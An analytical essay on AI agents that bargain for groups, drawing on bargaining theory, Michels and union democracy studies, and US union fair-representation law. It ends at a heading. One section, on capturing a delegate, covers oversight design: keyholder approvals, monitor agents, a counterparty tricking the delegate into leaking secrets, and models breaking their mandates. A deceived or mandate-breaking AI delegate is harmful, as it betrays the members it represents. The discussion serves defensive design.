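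Suppose a government lets four agents decide how to divide some land between a reserve and a mine. Unless all four agree, the government will sell the land to a buyer none of them wants. Three agents act for wilderness lovers and value only p, the share of the land that stays wild. The fourth acts for a mining company and values only the rest, 1 − p.

The Nash solution maximises p × p × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of land that stays wild. A small increase in p raises p × p × p at a proportional rate of 3/p and lowers 1 − p at a proportional rate of 1/(1 − p). The product is largest when these rates are equal, which happens at p = 3/4, so 75% of the land stays wild. If the three wilderness agents merge into one, the product becomes p × (1 − p), and only 50% stays wild. In general, if one side has k agents and the other has m, the first side gets a share of k/(k + m).

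Many people would find 75% fair, since three of the four parties want wilderness. *Fair mixing* (2017) turns that intuition into a requirement for cases where people choose a mixture of outcomes and each person either likes or dislikes each outcome. Any s of the n people should be able to secure their preferred mixture with probability s/n. The paper also sets a standard for groups that agree less closely. If all s members like at least one outcome in common, their average satisfaction should be at least s/n. The Nash product meets this standard, so it would protect the wilderness lovers even if they disagreed about other things.

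But the result depends on the number of agents, and copying an AI agent costs very little. The mining company could send three agents instead of one, which would cut the reserve to 50%. The wilderness lovers could respond with 30, raising it to 91%, and the company could then send 300, all without any change in what either side values or how many people it has. This race is less destructive than the one to raise floors, where both sides could end up with nothing, but it favours whoever can pay for the most copies.

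The remedy is to give each side a fixed weight and let it divide that weight among as many agents as it likes. If the wilderness side has a weight of 3 and sends k agents, each agent's p enters the product with an exponent of 3/k. The k terms multiply to p³ whatever k is, so sending more agents doesn't increase the side's influence.

The weights then have to come from something hard to copy, either people or resources. Weighting by people requires checks against fake members and could give a popular cause nearly everything. Weighting by resources such as money or land favours the rich and may also count the same advantage twice. A company that can afford a long court battle already has a better disagreement point, and the Nash solution gives it a larger share for that before anyone assigns weights. People therefore seem the better basis when the parties are deciding about something none of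 them owns.

Somebody also has to enforce the weights. A government or mediator could do it here, but a company buying land from the community has no reason to accept that 100 members deserve 100 times the company's weight. In an ordinary sale, bargaining strength depends more on whose consent the buyer needs.

### When merging helps

In the 90-unit example, the outsider needed both of the people who merged, so merging left them with one veto instead of two. Members usually gain by merging when a buyer can manage without some of them.

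Suppose two members each own a valley, and a power company would gain 80 from a dam in either one or 100 from dams in both. A member who bargains separately, expecting the other to sell, bargains over only the extra 20 and gets half, 10. One agent for both members bargains over the full 100 and gets 50, or 25 each. *Buyers' alliances for bargaining power* (Chae and Heidhues, 2003) traces this explanation of why members gain by bargaining together to earlier work on suppliers who can replace each other, such as workers who form a union.

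Their own contribution concerns parallel bargaining, in which allies deal with different counterparties and don't compete. Farmers' cooperatives that buy seed and fertiliser are an example. Merging can still help here, for two reasons:

- If one negotiation fails, the merged party still has the other deal. With something to fall back on, it can afford to be bolder in both.
- If a negotiation fails, the members share the loss. People who would rather risk half the amount twice than the full amount once will be bolder when they share.

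Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, give the example of two cable television companies, each negotiating with a broadcaster in its own city. Suppose each pair has 90 units to split. The broadcasters value every unit equally, but each cable company values money by its square root, so extra units matter less as it gets richer. A cable company bargaining alone gets 30. If the two merge and split their combined gains equally, their method gives them about 41 from each broadcaster. The entire increase comes from having the other deal to fall back on.

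The advantage depends on members being averse to risk. If the cable companies valued every unit equally, they would get 45 from each broadcaster with or without a merger. Agreeing in advance how to divide the proceeds also helps. Chae and Heidhues note that an alliance can gain as a whole while one member loses, and that without a binding contract that member may refuse to join.

A wilderness community would probably gain less from parallel bargaining than a cooperative does. Members who care about two forests still have the second if they lose the first, whether or not they share an agent. They also can't divide the loss among themselves, because each of them feels all of it. The theory fits better when members bargain over things they hold separately, such as their own land.

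Merging can also help when the other side doesn't know what members would accept. *Hanging Together or Hanged Separately* (Konrad and Cusack, 2014) models a seller with one item for each of two buyers. Each buyer's value for the item is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only that buyer knows it. If the seller deals with them separately, its best price is 1/2. If the buyers must both accept or both refuse, a refusal by either one blocks both sales, so the seller lowers its price to 1/3.

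Bargaining jointly in this way raises each buyer's expected gain from 0.125 to 0.148, even though the chance of getting the item falls from 50% to 44%. The seller loses more than the buyers gain, so the total gain for all three falls from 0.75 to about 0.59. The buyers' advantage shrinks as their values become more alike and disappears when they always match, because two identical buyers are no harder to satisfy than one. Joint bargaining is therefore most useful to a community whose members disagree, though they will miss more deals.

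### Privacy, cost and mistakes

If the community can fix its weight in advance, or the buyer can't do without the community, members may have no strategic reason to prefer one design over the other and would have to choose on practical grounds.

A single leak could reveal all 100 members' exchange rates if one group delegate holds them, but only one rate if each member has a personal delegate. Suppose each agent has an independent 5% chance of leaking what it holds. Both designs leak five members' rates on average, but personal delegates would almost certainly leak a few, which is enough for the counterparty to guess roughly where the median is. Personal delegates are much worse at protecting a secret that every agent must hold, such as the group's floor, because the chance that at least one of the 100 would leak it is over 99%.

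Personal delegates also have to talk to each other. One hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, though a shared coordinator can avoid most of these conversations. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes rules for agents that work for different people and have no common boss. In a test, three agents reviewing connected pieces of software finished in 27 seconds under these rules, compared with 132 seconds when a person coordinated them one at a time. The agents spent about as long thinking in both cases, and nearly all the saving came from less waiting. Such rules could also save time for a nature community's agents, but they wouldn't settle its members' disagreements about the forest.

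A group delegate can be consistent more easily because it can keep a running total of what the community has given up. With personal delegates, one might promise an end to protests while another is helping to organise one. Personal delegates also still need an aggregation rule. If they vote by majority on each new offer, they can cycle among the options without settling on one, just as the members themselves can.

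Each design makes accountability difficult in a different way. A member can dismiss a bad personal agent, but needs other members' support to dismiss the group's agent. When 100 personal agents produce a bad deal together, though, it may be hard to tell which one caused it. Qian and colleagues address this by requiring agents to announce what they intend to do before doing it, and by linking every action to the person the agent works for. Each person can then check the record independently.

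Personal delegates limit the damage from a faulty agent, since each represents only one member, while a faulty group delegate can commit everyone to a bad deal. They offer less protection if they all run on the same model, because they may share its biases and be vulnerable to the same manipulation. Members would have to use models from different developers to get the full benefit, but richer members might then buy better representation than the rest, a problem a group delegate avoids by giving everyone the same negotiator.

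### Krier's bargaining clubs

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the most ambitious case for personal agents. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict privately if transaction costs were low. These are the costs of finding each other, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. They are usually high, so governments impose crude general rules instead. Krier expects AI to make these costs very small. Each person would have an agent that knew their preferences in detail, such as a parent's wish to keep diesel trucks off the street where their asthmatic child lives, and negotiated constantly on their behalf.

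Krier expects these agents to bargain together sometimes. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, the homeowners' agents could form a bargaining club. Each owner would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If a factory wanted to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price. Krier suggests that agents could also represent whole neighbourhoods or cities. His proposal therefore includes group delegates too, but individuals' agents create them as needed and can dissolve them afterwards.

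Bargaining as a coalition would help people who share a concern but have never organised. A coalition that makes a final offer also avoids the joint-bargaining paradox, because it doesn't split the gains equally with the other side. This strategy works only if the developer believes the offer is final.

Owners can sometimes get more money by exaggerating how much they need, though they risk killing the deal. Krier argues that they would have no reason to exaggerate, because of that risk and because everyone would get the same payment. But suppose three owners need $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. The equal payment has to be at least $60,000. If one of them claims to need $80,000, all three get $80,000, provided the developer is willing to pay $240,000.

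He also suggests taxing owners regularly on the value they claim, to deter absurd demands, or reducing the voting weight of those who make such demands repeatedly. A group that vetoes a project would also have to compensate everyone who lost out. These remedies make sense for a homeowner hoping for a windfall, but they work badly for the 25 members whose high exchange rates are sincere. Under a tax on claimed values, someone who considered a forest sacred would have to pay for saying so, and the 25 would pay five times as much as the 35.

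The opposite problem arises when members have to pay to save something. Suppose a forest is worth $100 to each of 10,000 residents, and its owner would leave it standing for $500,000, or $50 each. An agent loyal only to its own resident would try to let the others pay, since one missing payment hardly matters. Each agent could promise to pay only if enough others did, but it would still do better for its resident by leaving the payment to others. Faster bargaining doesn't remove this incentive. A value community with a membership fee and a group delegate largely avoids the problem because its members have already paid.

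Krier acknowledges that agents can't decide who starts with which rights, such as whether a factory has a right to pollute or its neighbours have a right to clean air. He leaves this to democratic politics. The starting allocation affects more than who pays whom, because a poor farmer may sell a right cheaply just to get cash. Krier suggests publicly funded agents for people who can't afford good ones. He also accepts that a government can break its own bargains, since no higher authority can enforce them, and hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage this.

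For questions about a community's values, Krier would replace prices with votes that count everyone equally. That is sensible, but it means his market helps least with the cases most like a value community's. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious than Krier about the market itself. They agree that AI agents would make it cheaper to search, communicate and make contracts, but they expect new problems such as congestion and prices that are deliberately hard to compare. They consider it an open empirical question whether people would be better off overall.

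### Combining the two

A community can use both kinds of agent. Each member could have a personal agent that knows their values well, while one group agent talks to the counterparty. The personal agents could instruct, monitor or replace the group agent.

The members' agents could instruct the group delegate without handing over the members' exchange rates. The delegate could describe an offer and ask each agent for a yes or no. For the offer of 3, it would get 75 yeses and 25 noes, which is enough to apply a majority rule. It would then have less information to leak, although it could work out many of the rates by asking about enough different offers.

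The rules designed by Qian and colleagues offer a useful model for monitoring. In their stricter version, an agent must get approval for an action before carrying it out. If a conflict remains unresolved for too long, the disputed part of the work freezes until someone with authority decides. A community would need to limit what counts as a conflict. If any personal delegate could freeze a deal because its member disliked the price, the 25 would block every offer below 10. A better rule would let monitors freeze a deal only when the delegate seems to have broken its mandate, for example by offering a valley that members had put off limits.

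Monitors also make leaks more likely. With the same 5% risk as before, giving ten of them access to the live talks would create a 40% chance of at least one leak, compared with over 99% for all 100. The community could pick the ten at random, but about one time in twenty, none of them would belong to the 25. Reserving a few places for members who oppose the deal would prevent this. The monitors should also run on a different model from the group delegate, or they may miss its mistakes.

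The power to replace the group's delegate is the strongest control over it. If the personal delegates can vote to dismiss it during talks, members are less likely to be stuck with an agent that has stopped representing them. However, the group's delegate can then no longer commit to rejecting any offer below a demanding minimum.

Members could also withdraw one at a time. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model a group whose members each choose whether to stay in it or bargain alone. Suppose three members and one outsider are dividing 90 units, everyone must agree, and each bloc counts equally. If the members stay together, they get 15 each. The first to leave gets 30, while the two who stay still get 15 each. One of those two then gains by leaving too, since all four people would get 22.5. If each bloc's weight matched its size, every member would get 22.5 from the start and nobody would gain by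 leaving. Counting people rather than agents therefore also helps hold a group together.

They prove that members who switch one at a time, each for their own benefit, never return to an earlier arrangement and always reach a stable one. Their real-world comparison is the party groups in the European Parliament, which usually don't act as single agents. National parties keep their independence and work together on issues where this suits all of them.

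A looser hybrid would pool only the proceeds and let each member consent separately. Imai points out in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that the paradox arises because a merged group has to act as a single player. In his earlier work with Naoki Watanabe, members who signed a contract to share their winnings but kept bargaining individually did exactly as well as before, provided they valued every unit equally.

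Imai then considers two cautious people, who value money by its square root, bargaining with a third person who values every unit equally. If all three bargain separately, the cautious pair get half of the total. If one of the pair represents both, they get only a third. But if they bargain separately and agree on a suitable way to share their winnings, they can get two-thirds. The agreement makes one of them bargain as toughly as the third person, and because that member's consent is essential, the other's caution no longer matters.

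Negotiating through personal delegates would suit members who each own land that a company can't do without. Each delegate would keep its veto, and a contract would divide the payment among all the members. If the company could easily build somewhere else, or play one owner off against another, the members should let a group delegate negotiate for them and use their personal delegates to watch it.

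## How do leaders and insiders take over a group's representative?

Whichever arrangement of agents a community chooses, a few people will be more involved in running it than the rest. Someone has to write the group delegate's instructions, read its reports and pay its bills, and in a community of volunteers the same few people will often do this work. They can end up controlling the delegate even if nobody planned it.

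### Michels's argument

The sociologist Robert Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an abridgement of his 1911 book on political parties, argued that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few leaders. His evidence came from socialist parties and trade unions, where rule by a few was least to be expected because their members believed in equality. The argument has six steps:

1. People who are weak on their own can win only by organising.
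2. A large organisation can't settle its business by discussion among all its members. Ten thousand people can't meet every time something comes up, so they appoint delegates.
3. The delegates' work becomes complicated, and skilled, paid professionals replace ordinary members.
4. Members can no longer judge the professionals' work or easily find substitutes for them. They keep the right to dismiss their leaders but rarely use it.
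5. Most members don't mind, because they are glad that somebody else is doing the work.
6. Leaders come to see their posts as their own and protect them, for example by absorbing rivals or taking turns to nominate each other.

Michels summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

Michels emphasized the fourth step most. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in Italy's parliament resigned because they disagreed with the party's members about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them. Michels thought such resignations strengthened leaders by reminding members that nobody else was ready to do the job.

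Some early unions tried to prevent this. In one league of Italian farm workers, a candidate for chief needed four-fifths of the votes, and any member could inspect the accounts. The league's representative needed written authorization signed by every member before negotiating wages with employers. Many early English unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation. Michels reports that these practices were dying out because the work had come to require skills that a randomly chosen member might lack.

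An AI delegate weakens several of these steps. It can interview ten thousand people without gathering them in one place, and it supplies the negotiating skill, so members don't have to find a skilled negotiator among themselves. But it does nothing about apathy, and few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents had submitted. Checking an AI's work also takes skill, and the few members who have that skill could become as hard to replace as Michels's party officials.

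### The printers who kept two parties

In *Union Democracy* (1956), the best-known challenge to Michels, the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union. Lipset (1988) recalled that he first wrote about the printers as a student in 1943, because a large union with a working democracy seemed to contradict Michels's "iron law" of oligarchy. He and Trow later surveyed 434 ordinary members in New York, as well as workshop representatives and party leaders.

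The printers had two permanent parties that competed for the union's top posts. Jorrat's *"Union Democracy", a Limited Replication* reports that no other American union had such a system and that the printers had kept their democracy going for half a century.

Levi, Olson and colleagues (2008), in *Union Democracy Reexamined*, list the main conditions that the study credited:

- The printers were skilled and well educated.
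- Local branches ran their own affairs, so power was spread out.
- Printers socialised with each other outside work.
- Union officials earned hardly more than the members did.

The small pay gap meant that an official who lost an election could go back to printing without losing much, so officials had less reason to cling to office. But it is hard to say how much any one condition contributed, because the study relies almost entirely on comparing two factors at a time, according to AcaWiki's summary of the book, *Union democracy*.

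Jorrat's own research suggests that these conditions aren't enough. He studied a printers' union of about 500 members in Córdoba, Argentina. Its officials kept their printing jobs, earned about the same as everyone else and had no union newspaper to control. Even so, one group had run the union for most of its history and had rarely faced organised opposition. Jorrat found that the union had almost no posts that were independent of the leadership, whereas the American printers had many, including some in individual workshops.

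The American printers' democracy didn't last either. Levi and colleagues cite a later study that found the union drifting towards oligarchy. They contrast it with the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast, which stayed democratic even after container shipping had cut its membership. The dockworkers had no permanent parties, but their union ran a hiring hall where members met every day to get work and talk politics. Wilderness lovers scattered across a country have no such meeting place, and an online forum that few of them visit would be a poor substitute.

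In *Union Democracy*, Strauss (1991) sets a more modest standard, which is whether members can oppose and replace their leaders "without great personal cost". He doesn't expect most members to take part. In his composite portrait of a factory branch with 3,000 members, about 3% come to meetings, but they are enough to keep the officers in check. An AI delegate could make opposition easier by helping dissenters find each other, or riskier by identifying them to the leaders.

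There is some evidence that accountable leaders also get better deals. Labor Notes' *Democracy Is Power* compares two contracts between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union. The same leadership negotiated both under similar conditions, but the 1990 contract was much better for workers than the 1987 one. Between the two, the US government had forced the union to let members elect its national officers. This is only one comparison, and Labor Notes is an activist organisation that campaigns for union democracy, but it makes sense that leaders who now needed members' votes would bargain harder.

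### Capture without bad intent

A few people can take over a group even if, unlike Michels's leaders, they aren't trying to keep their posts. In *Elite Capture* (2022), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes how the best-placed members of a group come to control resources or attention that could have served everyone in it. He thinks this rarely takes a conspiracy. Some people get into the room where the group makes its plans because they have education, money or contacts. They raise the problems they know about, and others defer to them as spokespeople for the whole group.

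Suppose the nature community's planning committee consists of keen climbers, and they list the places the delegate may never trade away. The list is full of mountains but has no marshes, so the delegate is free to trade every marsh in the country, even though nobody on the committee has anything against marshes.

Power in online groups is often very unequal. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill studied 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, and found that they became more oligarchic as they grew. Voting with digital tokens can concentrate power even more, because people can buy votes. The data company Chainalysis reported in *Dissecting the DAO* (2022) that in several major organisations that vote this way, less than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power.

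Giving everyone one vote doesn't solve the problem if some people are much more likely to use it. Suppose the delegate asks all 100 members for their exchange rates. All 25 who need 10 units of suffering prevented reply, because they feel strongly, but only 10 members reply from each of the other two groups, which have 40 and 35 members. The median of the 45 replies is 10, but the median for all 100 members is 2. The delegate would refuse the offer of 3, which 75 members want, even though everyone who replied was honest.

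### Why members might vote away their votes

*The Politics of Bargaining as a Group* (Anesi and Buisseret, 2023) presents a model in which one person ends up in control even though every member is attentive and rational.

In the main example, five members bargain together with a counterparty over two rounds. Only the counterparty knows whether its minimum price is low or high. Every member gains from a deal even at the high price, but how much each gains changes from round to round. Members who gain a lot want to offer the high price, which the counterparty is sure to accept, while those who gain less would rather try a lower offer and risk a refusal.

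For example, suppose the minimum price is equally likely to be 2 or 4, and the second round matters half as much as the first. In the second round, each member's benefit from a deal is equally likely to be 5 or 9.

In the first round, the group can make a generous offer of 4, which always succeeds but reveals nothing about the counterparty's minimum, or a tough offer of 3. An offer of 2 wouldn't work, because a counterparty with a minimum of 2 would refuse it to make the group think its minimum was 4. If offered 3, that counterparty does just as well by accepting as by refusing. The reply to an offer of 3 therefore reveals the minimum, and in the second round all five members will agree on what to offer.

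Knowing the minimum is especially valuable to someone who might lose a vote. If the group still doesn't know it in the second round, members with a benefit of 5 will want to offer 2 and members with a benefit of 9 will want to offer 4. Knowing the minimum is worth 0.75 units to a person who will decide alone in that round, but about 1.06 units to one of five members who will decide by majority. Each member therefore favours tougher offers than they would make alone. They do so partly to avoid disagreements later, unlike a delegate with a high floor, who is tough in order to win a larger share.

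Now suppose that in the first round Ana and Ben would each gain 5 from a deal, Cal would gain 6, and Dee and Eve would each gain 9. The table shows the total gain each can expect, with second-round gains counted at half their value.

| Members | Benefit from a deal now | Majority rule, with a tough first offer | Cal decides everything, with a generous first offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 5 | 3.00 | 2.38 |
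| Cal | 6 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Dee and Eve | 9 | 5.00 | 6.38 |

Under majority rule, Cal votes with Ana and Ben for the tough offer because he worries about losing the next vote. If he controlled both rounds, he would make the generous offer instead. Dee and Eve badly want a deal now, so they propose putting Cal in charge. He agrees, and the three have a majority.

Ana and Ben could respond by offering joint control to Dee and Eve. Anesi and Buisseret show that, when members care enough about the first round, the only stable outcomes with some benefits are rule by one member and joint rule by two.

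Anesi and Buisseret then let the group bargain indefinitely and change its voting rule before each round. Joint control doesn't last, because sooner or later one ruler will be desperate for a deal while the other hesitates. One of them will then end up with sole control, and nobody else will have a vote on changing the rule. Anesi and Buisseret prove that someone gains sole control with probability 1, whichever voting rule the group starts with. Even requiring unanimity doesn't prevent this, because in some round everyone will prefer handing over control to risking failed talks.

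Four assumptions do most of the work:

- Members are unsure of the counterparty's minimum price, which can change, so they never stop being unsure for long.
- Members' benefits change unpredictably. If they stayed the same, members of today's majority would know that they would win the next vote too, and would be no tougher than they would be alone.
- Members care much more about the current round than about later ones.
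- Members use the current voting rule to decide whether to change it, so a sole ruler can block any change.

An AI delegate wouldn't remove the first two. It might estimate the counterparty's minimum better than the members could, but the counterparty's AI would try to hide it, and members' needs would still change. As for the third, people who want a forest to last for centuries may be more patient than the model assumes, though probably not when the forest is about to be cleared.

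The delegate could remove the fourth. If members choose an aggregation rule before talks begin and can't change it until they end, nobody can trade away later votes to get a deal today. The delegate also wouldn't need to be tough to avoid losing a vote. The drawback is that members would be stuck with a bad rule until the talks ended. If they could rewrite the rule halfway through, the handover could happen as before, and whoever took control would also get a skilled negotiator who followed their orders.

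The model only partly fits the nature community. In the model, all members gain from any likely deal, but in the community, the 25 lose from any offer below 10 and wouldn't give up their votes to save the talks. Under majority rule, the other 75 could still give up the group's votes without their agreement.

Groups also aren't always tougher bargainers than individuals. Anesi and Buisseret cite experiments in which groups were tougher, but Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025) predict in *Crisis Bargaining with Collective Decision Making* that group voting can make bargainers more or less aggressive, depending on the payoffs. Behaviour in their experiment broadly fitted this prediction.

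### Five ways to capture an AI delegate

**Writing its instructions.** Leaders could change what the delegate does with instructions that sound harmless. For example, "Give priority to land inside national parks" would be enough to lose an unprotected canyon. Members might catch this when they vote on the finished deal, but they would see only the deals that the instructions had allowed.

The community could publish every instruction and require members to approve changes, as the Italian farm workers signed their negotiator's authority. Collecting ten thousand signatures is now easy, though many people would sign without reading. The larger problem is that the counterparty could read the instructions too. Members could keep the exchange rates and other limits in a private section and choose a few people at random to inspect it, but any inspector might leak it.

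Leaders can take over a delegate by supplying the data it learns from. Strauss notes that union officers usually control the union's newspaper and keep dissenting views out of it. A value community's archive of newsletters, speeches and press releases is likely to have the same slant, so a delegate that learned the community's values from it would mostly learn the leaders' values.

The delegate could instead learn from interviews of equal length with every member. In a community of 10,000, half-hour interviews would take 5,000 hours of members' time. Equal interviews also give a botanist who has spent thirty years in a valley no more influence than someone who has never been there. The delegate could take facts from the botanist and values from everyone, but members won't always agree on which is which. For example, whether a replanted forest counts as wilderness depends on both.

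**Answering its questions.** When the delegate is unsure about an offer, it asks the members, and those who reply most often will have the most influence. The simplest remedy is to ask members chosen at random. If the delegate picked 21 of the 100 members this way and all of them answered, the chance that most of them came from the 25 would be less than 1%.

Unions gave up choosing delegates by lot because negotiating took skill. People don't need that skill to say what they value, and the AI can do the negotiating, so choosing people by lot may work better now than it did in Michels's time. The drawbacks are mostly the time and money it takes. If busy people ignore the questions, leaders and insiders take over again, so the community has to remind or pay busy people to answer while the counterparty waits.

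**Changing it or switching it off.** A leader who can change the delegate or switch it off without anyone else's approval doesn't need to persuade the members. If the delegate reports that most of them oppose a deal, the leader can replace it with one that asks them the question differently. Members might be able to take the leader to court afterwards, but by then the deal may have done damage that a court can't reverse, such as flooding a canyon.

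To prevent a takeover, the community could give nine people keys to the system and require five of them to approve any change. Dissenters should choose some of the nine. Waiting for five approvals would be dangerously slow if the counterparty had tricked the delegate into revealing secrets, so any two keyholders should be able to pause the delegate. But two keyholders who hate a deal could kill it by pausing the delegate an hour before the deadline. Having pauses expire after a day unless more keyholders support them would reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

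The company that provides the AI may be the hardest insider to control, because members can't vote it out. It could change the delegate's behaviour in a routine update without the community noticing. It might also supply the counterparty's delegate, or want the land for a data centre.

A community could avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers and keeping the same version throughout the talks. The community would miss security fixes, and its delegate might be weaker than the counterparty's. Even the best open-weight model in Liu's tests sometimes broke its mandate. Someone would also have to maintain the computers, and that person could become indispensable in the way Michels described.

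If the community stays with a commercial supplier, it can at least make switching easy. It could keep its mandate and interview records in a form that any company's model can read, and regularly give a rival model the same offers to see whether it makes the same decisions. The community would have to pay for two models, and the comparison would miss any bias they shared. But if the models disagreed about whether to give up the canyon, members would have a reason to look more closely before either model signed anything.

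## What does the law demand of an agent that binds a whole group?

Any of these safeguards can fail, and members who discover a failure too late will want to know what their delegate owed them. US courts have considered a similar question since 1944, because labour law there lets one union bargain for workers who never chose it.

A union that wins the support of most workers in a bargaining unit, such as the staff of one factory, becomes the exclusive representative of all of them. The employer must bargain with the union and can't negotiate pay or hours with anybody else in the unit. Workers who voted against the union still work under the contract it signs. In return for this power, the courts hold the union to a duty of fair representation.

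### The firemen the union wouldn't admit

The duty comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944). Steele was a Black locomotive fireman. Most of the railroad's firemen were white and belonged to the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, so the Brotherhood was the exclusive representative of every fireman, even though its constitution barred Black men from joining.

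According to Steele's complaint, the Brotherhood told 21 railroads in March 1940, without telling the Black firemen, that it wanted to change the railroads' contracts so that they would eventually employ no Black firemen. Under the agreement it reached in February 1941, Black men could hold at most half of the firemen's jobs in each class of service in a district. White men would fill every vacancy until the Black firemen's share fell to that limit.

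Steele and four other Black firemen then shared a group of well-paid passenger jobs with one white fireman. That April the Brotherhood and the railroad disqualified all five Black firemen and gave the work to four white members with less seniority. Steele had no work for 16 days, then worked harder and worse-paid jobs on freight trains and a switch engine. He got passenger work back only after he sued.

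Alabama's highest court ruled against him. It held that the Railway Labor Act, which governs bargaining on railroads and airlines, gave the Brotherhood full power over firemen's contracts and did not require it to protect a minority, however badly it treated them.

The US Supreme Court reversed this. The Black firemen had never agreed to let the Brotherhood act for them, so its authority over them came entirely from the Act. The Act also stopped them from choosing another representative or bargaining for themselves. The Court compared the union's power to a legislature's and held that anyone with power to act for others takes on "a duty to exercise the power in their interest and behalf".

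The Brotherhood could still choose its own members, but it had to represent the other firemen fairly and in good faith. Where necessary, it had to tell them what it planned and listen to their views. It could agree to terms that hurt some firemen if the reason was relevant to the work, such as seniority or skill, but race was not a relevant reason. If the union breached these duties, courts could order it to stop and to pay damages, and the railroad couldn't keep the benefit of an unlawful contract.

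In *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Howard* (1952), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court protected people outside the group a union represented. The union, which was all white, had threatened to strike unless a railroad took brakemen's work away from Black "train porters", who had their own union. Three justices dissented, arguing that a union owes nothing to people it has never claimed to bargain for.

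### What workers may not negotiate for themselves

A worker might prefer to give up the union's protection and make a separate deal. The U.S. Supreme Court limited such deals in *J.I. Case Co. v. Labor Board* (1944). About 75% of the workers at a factory in Illinois had signed individual one-year contracts before a union won an election there. The company refused to bargain over anything in those contracts until they ran out. The Court held that the contracts couldn't delay or limit collective bargaining, even though nobody had forced the workers to sign them.

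The Court accepted that some workers might have got better terms by bargaining alone. It was suspicious of such terms because an employer can use them to weaken a union, and because they may leave the rest of the group worse off. A collective agreement can still leave room for individual bargaining, for example by setting only minimum pay.

In *Emporium Capwell Co. v. Western Addition Community Organization* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a minority that wanted to bargain for itself. In 1968 workers at a San Francisco department store complained to their union about racial discrimination in promotions. The union investigated, concluded that they were right and began the complaints procedure in its contract. Four workers thought this procedure couldn't fix discrimination across the whole store. They refused to testify, demanded talks with the company's president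 and picketed the store. The company fired two of them.

The Court held by eight votes to one that the National Labor Relations Act didn't protect the two workers, because they had been trying to bargain separately. Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that if each minority made its own demands, the groups would compete for the same few promotions and the employer couldn't satisfy them all. He added that minorities have other protections, since a bargaining unit should contain only people whose circumstances are similar enough, a 1959 law gives union members democratic rights, and the union has its duty of fair representation.

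Justice William O. Douglas objected that this made the workers "prisoners of the Union". He wrote that a breach of the duty is hard to prove and that a timid union can do as much damage as a hostile one. He would have required workers to go to the union first but allowed them to act alone once its response was clearly inadequate. *Prisoners of the Union*, a later article, calls the decision a major step in turning exclusive representation into a weapon against civil rights.

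The facts favoured Marshall's side because this union was pursuing the complaint and needed the testimony the four refused to give. But the rule also binds workers whose union does very little, and Douglas's proposal would have helped them without letting every group bargain separately from the start.

### How bad a bargain the law tolerates

A union can meet this duty and still leave some of the workers it represents worse off. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Huffman* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a contract that gave Ford workers seniority for military service they had done before joining the company. Huffman, himself a veteran, sued for about 275 workers who had dropped in the seniority ranking and been out of work as a result. Under the contract, a man whose time at Ford was 17 months shorter than Huffman's credited total could rank above him. The Court upheld the contract, saying that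 unions must be allowed "a wide range of reasonableness" as long as they act honestly and in good faith.

Under the usual test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), a union breaches its duty only if its conduct is "arbitrary, discriminatory, or in bad faith". Benjamin Owens lost his job at a meatpacking plant because the company's doctor thought his blood pressure was too high. His union took his complaint through four of the procedure's five stages and paid for another medical examination. When the results went against him, it refused to take the case to the last stage, arbitration. A jury awarded Owens about $10,000, but the Court overturned the award because he couldn't win just by proving that he had been fit to work.

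Some scholars had argued that every worker should have a right to arbitration. Others wanted unions to have wide discretion, limited only by a ban on obvious wrongs such as racial discrimination. The Court took a middle position. A union can't ignore a good complaint or handle it carelessly, but if every worker could insist on arbitration, the cost might overwhelm the system. At this company's plants, only one of 967 complaints over about two years had gone to arbitration.

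The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Air Line Pilots Association, International v. O'Neill* (1991) showed how much bad bargaining this allows. In 1983 Continental Airlines went into bankruptcy, abandoned its contract with the pilots' union and cut pilots' pay and benefits by more than half. The pilots went on strike. Two years later, Continental had 1,600 pilots at work and 1,000 still on strike. It then advertised many future posts, including 441 for captains and first officers, and announced that they had all gone to working pilots.

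The union feared that the strikers would have no jobs to go back to, so it settled. Strikers who dropped their legal claims could return and share the new posts. Working pilots got the first 100 captains' jobs, returning strikers got the next 70, and the two groups then got equal numbers. Strikers who preferred to leave could usually take $4,000 for each year they had worked. Those who kept their legal claims had to wait until the others were back. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* supports the union, but reports that it agreed to this without telling the strikers or holding a vote.

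Some of the strikers sued, and an appeals court held that a jury could find the deal worse than surrender. If the union had simply called off the strike, seniority might have given the strikers first claim on all the new posts. The Supreme Court assumed this was true and still ruled unanimously for the union. It held that a bargain is arbitrary only if it was irrational given the facts and the law at the time. In 1985 nobody could be sure the strikers would win those posts in court. The settlement gave them some of the posts quickly, and almost a third of the strikers chose the money it offered instead.

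The union had wanted an even weaker duty. It argued that courts should check only whether a union is honest and treats people equally, because members can vote out incompetent officers. The Court replied that a union, like a lawyer or trustee, must also represent people adequately.

The union's argument works best when incompetence hurts most of the members. It helps a minority like the 25 much less, because they could lose every election, and Steele couldn't even join the union that bargained for him. But the Court's standard doesn't protect a minority much better, since a deal can be worse than giving up and still be lawful.

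### When one agent isn't enough

The Ford workers had one agent even though some gained at others' expense. Courts are stricter about class actions, in which a few people sue for a large group and the result can bind members who took no part.

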